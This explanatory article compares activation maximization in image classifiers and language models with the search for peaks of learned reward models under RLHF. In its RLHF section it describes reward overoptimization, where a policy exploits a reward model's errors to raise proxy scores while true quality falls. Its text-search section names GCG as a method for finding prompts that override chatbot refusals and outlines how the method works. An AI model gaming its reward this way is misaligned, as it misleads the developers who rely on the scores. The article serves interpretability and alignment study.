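# What activation maximization shows about where learned reward models peak

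## What are activation maximization and reward models?

Activation maximization is a method for studying what a neural network responds to. A researcher picks one number the network computes, such as the activity of a single neuron or the score for the class "bell pepper", and searches for the input that makes this number as large as possible. A reward model is a neural network that estimates, as a single score, how good people would find a response, an image or a behaviour. Developers use reward models to train language models by adjusting the language model until its answers score highly.

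Activation maximization and reward models both involve a search on a learned scoring function, which is a rule, learned from examples rather than written by a programmer, that turns inputs into numbers. The function gives a score to every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, but training checks the scores only on the examples. A peak is an input that gets the highest score, either overall or within the region searched. Training does not ensure that a peak lies near the examples.

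### Climbing with the weights frozen

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents activation maximization as a search for the "preferred stimuli" of artificial neurons, like earlier searches in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. Activation maximization builds the input from scratch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that this separates what causes the response from what merely tends to accompany the cause. If we instead ran thousands of photographs through the network and kept the ones with the highest activation, we might find that a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, but we couldn't tell from that photograph whether the bird or the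 branch was responsible.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the technique its name. They held the network's weights θ fixed and looked for the image x, of a fixed overall intensity, with the largest activation a(θ, x). Their search began with random pixels. At each step they computed the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Then they moved the whole image a small distance in that direction:

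x ← x + ε ∂a/∂x

Here ε is the step size. After each step they rescaled the image to the average intensity of the training examples, because otherwise the search could raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. They repeated both steps until the activation stopped rising.

Activation maximization uses the same calculus as ordinary training, but it changes the input instead of the weights. In training, the examples stay fixed and each update moves the weights θ in the direction that reduces the network's error L: θ ← θ − ε ∂L/∂θ.

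Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum instead of the highest one. Erhan and colleagues therefore started from nine random images for each unit, in networks they had trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural scenes. They were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. These networks were small, with three hidden layers, but Nguyen and colleagues note that later work often saw similar convergence. They add that this convergence can be misleading. One face-detecting neuron responded to both human and lion faces, and a single maximized image may not show both.

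It also matters whether one maximizes the raw class score or the class probability. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies the same update rule to modern image networks. It uses the raw score because the probability of "ladybug" can rise when the scores of all other classes fall, even if its own score does not rise. Nguyen and colleagues see an advantage in using the probability, because an image with a maximal raw score for "hartebeest" will probably score high for "impala" too, and so may not show what is distinctive about the hartebeest class.

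Without further constraints, the search usually produces images that people cannot recognize. Researchers therefore maximize a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images. This penalty is one kind of image prior. Other priors restrict the search to images that a generator network can produce.

### Scores learned from comparisons

An image classifier learns from labels such as "bell pepper". A good answer has no comparable label, and people are poor at scoring answers numerically. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that their labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings. Reward models learn from comparisons instead. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered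 "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the human preferred that answer. The dataset entry records this preference but doesn't give either answer a score.

The Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects such wins to scores. If the reward model gives responses A and B to the same prompt the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

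P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that the human chooses A is 50%. If A leads by 2, it is 88%, and if A leads by 4, it is 98%. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the observed choices by minimizing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each choice. If A leads by 2 and the human chose A, the loss is only 0.13. If the human chose B, the loss is 2.13, and the update narrows the gap. The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number.

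Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, so developers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. A reader therefore can't tell whether a reward of 9 is good or bad without knowing what other responses to the same prompt receive.

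### Training a language model against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure that puts a reward model to work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with an edition dated November 2026, still organizes its account of how developers refine language models around it. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, written π, because it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. (The letter x stood for an image above; here it is the prompt, and y is the thing that varies.) Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The goal is to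 maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that are rare under the reference policy. If a response is 20 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, its penalty is about 3β, because the logarithm of 20 is about 3. With β = 0.1, a value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the response needs about 0.3 of extra reward to offset the penalty.

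The standard reason for including the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that maximizing the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy within "the range where r is valid". Stiennon and colleagues note that the penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response.

Best-of-N is a simpler method that leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. This also moves the output away from the reference policy, by a divergence that depends only on N: log N − (N − 1)/N. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) raised N from 1,000 to 60,000, which increased the divergence from about 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to about 10.

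The reward model's score is a proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is the true reward. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues produced it by weakening the KL penalty step by step, and they had people judge the resulting summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but under strong optimization the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. For a post by someone who wanted to take up gymnastics, the strongly optimized policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a string of complaints and question marks.

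Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with those of a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimized against the proxies, and saw the gold score rise and then fall. This set-up makes the "true" reward available for every response, but that reward comes from another network, which may share some of the proxy's errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a similar set-up to study how much the training data matters. In their account, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons M, whichever is smaller. On that rule, ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful divergence by only about 2.3 nats.

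The two problems line up as follows.

| | Activation maximization | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | An image | The probabilities of responses |
| What stays fixed | The classifier's weights | The reward model's weights |
| What the search maximizes | Class score or neuron activation | Average proxy reward |
| What restrains the search | Image prior | KL penalty toward the reference policy |
| What failure looks like | High score, unrecognizable image | High proxy reward, low true reward |

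The match is not exact. Activation maximization returns one input, while RLHF returns a policy that spreads its probability over many responses.

### Three ways to look for a peak

The surest way to find a reward model's highest-scoring response is to score every candidate. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten reward models, using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and every possible single-token response. A token is a word or word fragment. This took about 128,000 or 256,000 evaluations per model, depending on its vocabulary, and it identifies the best single-token response with certainty. The method is impractical for longer responses, because even the smaller vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token responses and two quadrillion three-token ones. Best-of-N also scores every candidate,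 but its candidates are only the responses sampled from the reference policy.

For longer inputs, one can use direct search, which improves a single candidate step by step, as in gradient ascent on pixels. Text is harder because there is no halfway point between two tokens, but one can still use gradients to choose which token to swap. Christian and colleagues used a method like this for longer responses. Direct search can find strings that no language model would write. It can also get stuck on a local peak, so a poor result may be due to a weak search.

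Training a policy is the least direct way to find a reward model's peaks. The policy may stop far from any peak because the KL penalty keeps it close to the original model, or because training is limited. In a test case where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best reward attainable at each level of divergence, their policy was still well short of it after two million training samples. More training largely closed the gap.

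Small differences in reward are also an obstacle that more training does not easily remove, because the algorithm learns by comparing the rewards of responses that the policy generates. Suppose that nearly everything the policy is likely to write for a prompt scores between 1.00 and 1.01, while a strange string that it almost never writes would score 9. The sampled responses then differ too little in reward for the algorithm to learn much from them. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt shrinks toward zero as the spread of rewards under the policy shrinks, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, a considerable share of the prompts had this problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes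 a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the result to training time. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement grows as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes the bound ten times longer, even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

A language model's good behavior after RLHF is therefore only weak evidence that its reward model has good peaks, because training may never have gone near them. Learning what the peaks look like requires another way of searching for them. Another question is whether a prior, either a preference for natural images or a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, keeps the search in a region where high scores are still meaningful.

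## What do maximized images look like, without a prior and with one?

Without a prior, a maximized image usually looks like noise. For their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and followed the gradient of the "bell pepper" score in CaffeNet, a version of the image classifier AlexNet. CaffeNet classified the result as a bell pepper, but people see only a high-frequency pattern, one that changes sharply from pixel to pixel.

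### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that it is easy to find what they called fooling images, which a classifier labels with high confidence although people see nothing of the class in them. They had hoped their search would produce recognizable objects.

The search mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. The program stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it copies one of these images, alters the copy at random and scores it for every class. The copy then replaces the stored image for every class in which it scores higher.

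The researchers ran this search with two encodings, or ways of storing an image. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which change independently, and the search starts from noise. In the indirect encoding, a small network built from functions such as sine waves and bell curves computes each pixel's colour from its position. A single change to this network can alter the whole image, and the results tend to have symmetries and repeated shapes. The indirect encoding can produce recognizable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used it to breed images by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's labels for these images often matched the names people had given them. The encoding therefore could not be the whole reason if the search against AlexNet produced unrecognizable images.

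Within 200 generations, both encodings produced images that look nothing like digits but that LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, classified with a median confidence of 99.99%. The search was less successful against AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.59%, although it found static-like images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about AlexNet's confidence for real photographs. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence.

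In many of the images, a viewer who knows the label can recognize some feature of the class. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image has red stitching on white. These features often repeat across the whole image. When the researchers deleted some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence usually fell a little, so the extra copies had generally added to the score.

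Fooling images evolved against one network can also fool another with different weights. The researchers trained two copies of the ImageNet classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved against one of them, though both were at least 99% confident for only about 6%. When the researchers evolved images against the average confidence of three different networks, they still found images with an average confidence of 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

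The researchers also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as a new class. This failed for digits, where evolution still found new images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images into the new class. It had learned to detect the style of the indirect encoding, which is much narrower than giving low scores to everything that isn't a photograph.

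### Why unnatural images can score high

An image classifier learns to separate classes. Suppose a network has to tell limes from lemons, and every training image shows one or the other. It can do this by colour alone with hardly any errors, using a lime score that rises with the amount of green and a lemon score that rises with the amount of yellow. A plain green square would then get a higher lime score than any photograph of a lime. Training doesn't correct this, because the loss measures only errors on the training images, which include no green squares.

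Converting scores to probabilities hides the problem. With two classes, the probability of "lime" follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with class scores in place of response scores. The probabilities of lime and lemon must add up to 1, so the network cannot output "neither". If the lime score exceeds the lemon score by a little over 9, the confidence in lime is 99.99%, whether or not the image shows a fruit.

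Nguyen and colleagues give a geometric version of this explanation. Image space has very many dimensions, and the region that a classifier assigns to a class can be far bigger than the region that photographs of the class occupy. An image in the assigned region that is far from the border with other classes can get very high confidence even if it is also far from every photograph. A model that also estimated P(image), the probability of seeing the image at all, could lower its confidence on strange inputs. In 2014 no such model worked well on data as varied as ImageNet. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't estimate how probable its inputs are either, because its loss depends only on score differences.

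This explains why unnatural images can score high, but not why gradient ascent finds noise in particular. *Feature Visualization* attributes the noise partly to the structure of the networks. Many image networks skip positions as they scan an image, or merge blocks of neighbouring values into one. The gradient computed backwards through these steps is larger for some pixels than for their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, and gradient ascent adds that pattern to the image.

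### Hand-designed priors

The first priors were simple penalties. With a penalty R(x), each step follows two gradients, one toward a higher activation and one toward a lower penalty:

x ← x + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

The pixel-norm penalty is half the sum of the squared pixel values of x, the image minus the average training image. Its gradient is x itself, so the update becomes x ← (1 − ε₂)x + ε₁ ∂a/∂x. Each step shrinks the image slightly toward the average and then adds the scaled activation gradient. This prevents extremely bright or dark pixels but allows moderate noise.

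Total variation penalizes noise directly by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of 200 pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (1) has a total of 199, while a row that fades evenly from black to white has a total of 1. However, the squared version of this penalty also penalizes sharp edges, which real objects have, more than soft ones.

Blurring has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. Before each gradient step, the program replaces the image with a slightly blurred copy r(x):

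x ← r(x) + ε₁ ∂a/∂x

The operation r can be anything, even an operation that has no gradient. Blurring removes fine noise but also weakens real edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces this damage.

Jitter and rotation work differently. At each step the program applies a small random transformation τ, such as a shift by a few pixels, and follows the gradient of the transformed image's activation:

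x ← x + ε₁ ∂a(τ(x))/∂x

A noise pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel loses its effect when the image is shifted, but a shifted picture of a dog's head still looks like a dog's head. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

Jitter goes back to DeepDream, the hallucinatory images that Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka presented at Google in 2015. Google later announced *Feature Visualization* as work that builds on DeepDream. DeepDream maximizes the sum of a whole layer's squared activations instead of a single neuron's activation. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so the units that already respond most have the most influence on the next step. The search therefore amplifies whatever patterns the layer has begun to detect.

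*Feature Visualization* also changes the variables of the search. One can write any image as a sum of wave patterns, in which coarse waves carry the large shapes and fine waves carry the detail. The search adjusts the strengths z of these waves instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w · z),  z ← z + ε ∂a/∂z

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into pixels, and the weights w are larger for coarse waves. A step of a given size therefore changes large shapes more than fine detail. Combining this weighting with jitter and rotation produced much clearer images. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the images show edges for the early layers, then textures and patterns, and finally parts of objects.

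The change of variables doesn't move the peaks, because every image remains available at the same score. It only changes which images the search reaches first. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether a longer search would bring the noise back. Changing the variables seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even with all other priors switched off. But the activation keeps rising as the number of steps grows, which suggests that the search stops well short of a peak. Some of the clarity may therefore come from stopping early, much as a language model can look well behaved because its training never came near the reward model's peaks.

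All these priors correct the statistics of small areas, but none ensures that the areas fit together. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe "bell pepper" images with several pieces of pepper scattered around instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin. The scattering may also be a side effect of searching pixel by pixel, since adding another piece of pepper is easier than assembling a whole one. Starting from an average of real photographs and concentrating the changes near the centre of the image both helped somewhat, but they added settings that need tuning.

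### Generator priors

To get whole objects, Nguyen and colleagues stopped searching over pixels. In their method DGN-AM (Deep Generator Network Activation Maximization), a generator network G turns a code h, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. The search looks for the code whose image G(h) produces the highest activation:

h ← h + ε₁ ∂a(G(h))/∂h − ε₂ ∂R(h)/∂h

The weights of both networks stay fixed. The gradient runs back from the activation through the classifier to the image, and then through the generator to the code. A pixel search over CaffeNet's inputs adjusts about 155,000 values independently, but changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, in ways the generator learned from ImageNet photographs. The penalty R now applies to the code and, along with limits on the code's values, keeps it in the range where the generator produces realistic images.

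The generator's developers ran photographs through CaffeNet, recorded the 4,096 activations of one of its last layers, and trained the generator, G, to reconstruct each photograph from those activations. They also trained G against a second network, which was trained to distinguish G's output from real photographs.

DGN-AM produces whole objects with natural colours. Nguyen and colleagues consider its images more realistic than those of the earlier methods, though they call this judgement subjective. But the images lack variety and resemble the nine validation photographs that activate the unit most. A later version, which added some noise at each step and a learned model of which codes are realistic, produced more diverse images.

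### Matching the statistics of photographs

A generator can add content of its own, so other researchers looked for a weaker prior. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the frequency-space method's failure on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The maximized images had far more high-frequency content than photographs do, and people could not interpret them.

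Their method, MACO, fixes this content in advance. Each wave in an image has a magnitude r, which says how strong it is, and a phase φ, which says where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)),  φ ← φ + ε ∂a/∂φ

The choice rests on experiments showing that people recognize objects mainly by phase. Every image during optimization has a natural balance of coarse and fine detail, so MACO needs no penalty. It uses only two random transformations, cropping and added noise. Fel and colleagues also tested whether other classifiers recognized the images. When they maximized classes of ResNetV2, VGG16 gave the intended label to 90% of the MACO images and 20% of those from the frequency-space method.

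Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that MACO images often repeat the same pattern many times, despite their natural balance of detail. In their tests, the network ResNet50 gave the intended label to only 29% of MACO images. This is hard to reconcile with the 90% from VGG16, but the two teams used different networks and image sizes.

VITAL gives up maximization. For a class, it takes a random selection of photographs from that class and records how strongly each channel, or pattern detector, responds at each position. It then adjusts the new image until its responses have the same distribution:

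x ← x − ε ∂D/∂x

To compute the mismatch D, the program sorts each channel's responses from high to low, for the new image and the photographs, and takes the average squared difference between the two lists. Suppose a channel detects shiny green skin, and in photographs of a single pepper its responses at five positions are 9, 1, 0, 0 and 0. An image with three scattered fragments might give 9, 9, 9, 0 and 0. The squared differences are 0, 64, 81, 0 and 0, which average to a mismatch of 29, and the search removes fragments to reduce it. For neurons inside the network, VITAL also weights each response by its relevance to the neuron under study, so that the grass behind an animal doesn't appear in the image for an ear detector.

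ResNet50 gave the intended label to 99.9% of the VITAL images. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognized 67% of them, compared with 13% of the MACO images and 69% of real photographs. In a study, 58 participants described images in their own words, and their descriptions were closer to the true class names for VITAL images than for images from other methods. VITAL images still look more like paintings than photographs, and complex spatial arrangements remain a problem. Sorting may be one reason, because it discards the location of each response.

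VITAL's loss doesn't contain the class score, so its images can't show where that score peaks. They show what a network computes for typical photographs of a class, selected by their labels.

### What came from the network and what from the prior

*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods on a spectrum, from a search without a prior, which finds noise, to a search through a dataset, which finds only real photographs, with their accidental combinations of objects and backgrounds. A stronger prior moves the result toward the photographs and makes it harder to tell whether a feature in the image came from the classifier or from the prior. For example, if a generator has learned from thousands of photographs that peppers are whole, a whole pepper in its output is poor evidence that the classifier responds to whole peppers.

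Fel and colleagues measured how much activation is lost when images are made more realistic. With the full MACO method, the average class score on a vision transformer was 5.1. When they removed the cropping, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, the score rose to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs of the class, as measured inside the network. Removing the random transformations from the frequency-space method raised its score from 3.2 to 12.4. The readable images therefore scored far below the highest-scoring ones. They add that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a flaw in the network.

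Even a readable image may not show how the network handles photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can manipulate the method. They altered a network so that its maximized images showed an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This is possible because maximized images differ so much from photographs that a network can process the two separately.

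Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar separation in an ordinary network, Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). If a maximized "cat" image shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. For every layer, they measured the correlation between the two sets of activations and scaled it so that 1 is the similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is that of two photographs from different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the maximized images scored close to 0, which means that the activations for photographs of cats were about as similar to those for a maximized cat as to those for photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

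Differences in edges and colours in the early layers would be harmless, but the low values extend into layers that respond to parts of objects. The test covers only the method from *Feature Visualization*, applied to the output classes of one network. A stronger prior might do better, and VITAL has an advantage on such a test because it directly matches activations in earlier layers.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well the results of a perfect search would predict a unit's other activations. Suppose we know the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, and both values. We can guess that any other image's activation is midway between the two values, which is wrong by at most half the range. They proved that no other way of using this information guarantees a smaller error for neural networks in general. The same holds for much simpler functions. Two functions can both rise from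 0 at one end to 1 at the other, and so have the same highest and lowest points, while one stays near 0 until just before the end and the other jumps almost to 1 at the start.

The proof concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that the maximized images of ordinary trained networks are uninformative. It does limit what we can infer about any learned score from its peak. A reward model's peak can be sensible or nonsensical regardless of how well the model ranks ordinary responses.

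### Do the images help people predict the network?

User studies test whether the images help people predict what activates a channel. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine reference images that activated a channel of Inception-V1 very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. The participants then had to say which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. In some trials the reference images were produced with the method of *Feature Visualization*, and in others they were photographs.

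In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people answered correctly 82% of the time with maximized images and 92% of the time with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people. People did not do significantly better on channels whose images looked especially easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones.

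Borowski and colleagues argue that an explanation is meant to show how the network treats natural inputs. For that purpose the comparison is fair, even though a test about photographs may favor photographs. But the comparison doesn't measure how well a maximized image shows the network's response to unusual inputs, which matters more when an optimizer chooses the inputs.

Supporters of maximized images had claimed that they separate what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 crowd workers. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph, with a square patch covering a different part of each, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes, for example, should choose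 the copy in which the eyes are visible. People were right about 67% of the time with maximized images as references and 60% of the time without any references. The images helped a little, but photographs worked equally well as references, so the study found no causal advantage for maximized images. A simple rule, choosing the copy that hides less of the main object, scored 63%.

Both results held beyond a single old network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks, using the task from the 2020 study. Photographs were more helpful than maximized images in every network for which the researchers tested both, including a robust classifier whose maximized images were better than those of its ordinary counterpart. For two networks,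 they also made the task slightly harder by choosing test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy then fell close to 50% with maximized images as references, and it fell sharply with photographs too. The most extreme examples, whether synthetic or real, were a poor guide to a unit's behaviour at only slightly lower activations.

These studies all used images in the style of *Feature Visualization*, and a better method might give better results. In 2023 Fel and colleagues repeated the patch experiment with 174 participants and three networks. Images from the older method again didn't improve results significantly compared with no images, but MACO images did. Fel and colleagues didn't include photographs as references, so we can't tell from their study whether MACO images help more than photographs.

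### The defenders' reply

Defenders of maximized images recommend using them together with photographs. *Feature Visualization* shows why with the example of one neuron. A single maximized image, with two eyes and downward curves, suggested that the neuron responds to the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and fur texture looked like the better explanation. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the neuron showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

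The 2019 survey includes a direct test of whether a generator invents what people see. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, then maximized its classes using a generator that had learned from normal photographs. The images came out with swapped colours. The generator could also produce blurry and cut-up images when a network responded most strongly to them. This shows that the prior doesn't erase everything unusual about a network. But colour is a simple property, and the test doesn't settle whether a whole pepper comes from the classifier or the generator.

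Geirhos and colleagues accept that maximized images are useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. The best examples in the survey fit that advice. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without any birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. In another case, they maximized the classes of a network that recognizes activities in videos, and got frames that had little to do with one another. This suggested that the network ignored the order of events. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's top labels stayed much the same.

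## Does the same happen when the input is text?

The same happens with text, but only in part. Searching for high-scoring text without a prior usually produces gibberish that mixes scripts, punctuation and word fragments, much as the same search on images produces noise. But when the target is a narrow feature inside a language model, people can often tell from the gibberish what the feature responds to.

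### Why text is harder to search

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to apply DeepDream to BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. There is no halfway point between two tokens, so a search can't change one gradually into another. But a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a search can change those numbers gradually. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) maximizes the activations of BERT's neurons by adjusting input vectors instead of words. However, the final vector may be far from the embedding of any real token.

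Bäuerle and Wexler's search began with a weighted mixture of many tokens and slowly forced the weight onto a single one. They started from sentences that already activated the neuron strongly, but the search often ended with lower activation. In one run, the word "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but the search gave it a very low weight early on and narrowed to three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the tokens with the most similar embeddings, so the gradient provided little guidance toward "for".

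More successful searches use only real tokens. Zou and colleagues published one in 2023, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), as a way to find prompts that override a chatbot's refusals. GCG alternates between a hint and a test. For the hint, it uses the gradient to estimate how much the activation f would rise if token b replaced token a:

estimated gain = (E_b − E_a) · ∂f/∂E_a

Here E_a and E_b are the embeddings of the two tokens. The estimate is a linear approximation of f, which is accurate for tiny changes, but a token swap is a large change. GCG therefore picks at random from the most promising swaps, runs the network on each altered prompt and keeps the best one.

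These hints are noisy. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested them on 50 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. Swaps near the top of this list raised the activation hardly more often than swaps near the bottom, but when they did, they raised it by more. The results also depended on chance, as runs that began from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by about a fifth of the highest value in a large dataset.

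### Fluent dreaming

The first workable method for finding readable prompts came from Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), adds a fluency penalty to GCG, as a counterpart to an image prior. It maximizes

f(t) − λ H(t)

where f(t) is the activation for the prompt t and H(t) is the prompt's average cross-entropy. To compute H(t), the program takes the probability that a language model gives to each token after the tokens before it, and averages the negative logarithms. Predictable text has a low H. The weight λ sets how much activation the search will give up for more fluent text.

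Researchers often report fluency as perplexity, or e^H. In the Pile, a large collection of training text, 12-token passages have an average H of 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40. Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with an H below 6, a perplexity of about 400, as reasonably close to ordinary text.

The best λ varies by feature, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. At every step it makes 32 altered copies of each prompt and selects, for each λ, the best of all 256 copies. The result is a frontier, a set of prompts in which higher activation comes with lower fluency.

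In one test, the researchers looked for prompts that would make "dog" the next word in Pythia-12B, an open language model. The score was the logit difference, meaning the raw score of "dog" minus that of its strongest competitor. They excluded prompts that contained "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeated the word. These are four of the seven prompts on the frontier:

| Logit difference | Perplexity | Prompt |
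|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a` |
| 0.97 | 91 | `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` |
| 3.24 | 208 | `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` |

After the first prompt, the most probable other token is about five times as probable as "dog", but after the last prompt, "dog" is about 100 times as probable as any other token. Going from the third prompt to the fourth adds 1.38 to the logit difference and 4.5 to the cross-entropy, so it improves the objective only if λ is below about 0.3.

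Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO 60 times on a single neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". At a cross-entropy of 4, EPO's prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than any passage found by searching 500 million tokens of the Pile. EPO also found the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie example, if". The combinations suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately and adds their effects, much as repeated features raised the class scores of fooling images. A dataset search would be very unlikely to show this, because people rarely write such combinations.

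The neuron's link to examples was clear only near its highest activations. At activations up to 5, it also responded to many prompts unrelated to examples. The highest activation reached in each of the 60 runs ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Another neuron, in an early layer, was hard to interpret even at its highest activations, where it seemed to respond to words for components, numbered lists and the word "depending".

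The highest scores also tended to lie outside ordinary text. For random combinations of a layer's activations, EPO found higher values than a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile. But when the researchers kept only the more predictable prompts, those with a cross-entropy below 6, the dataset search found slightly higher values.

### Sparse-autoencoder latents

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a language model represents more features than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these features. It takes the activations h at one layer of the language model, computes a much longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

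z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

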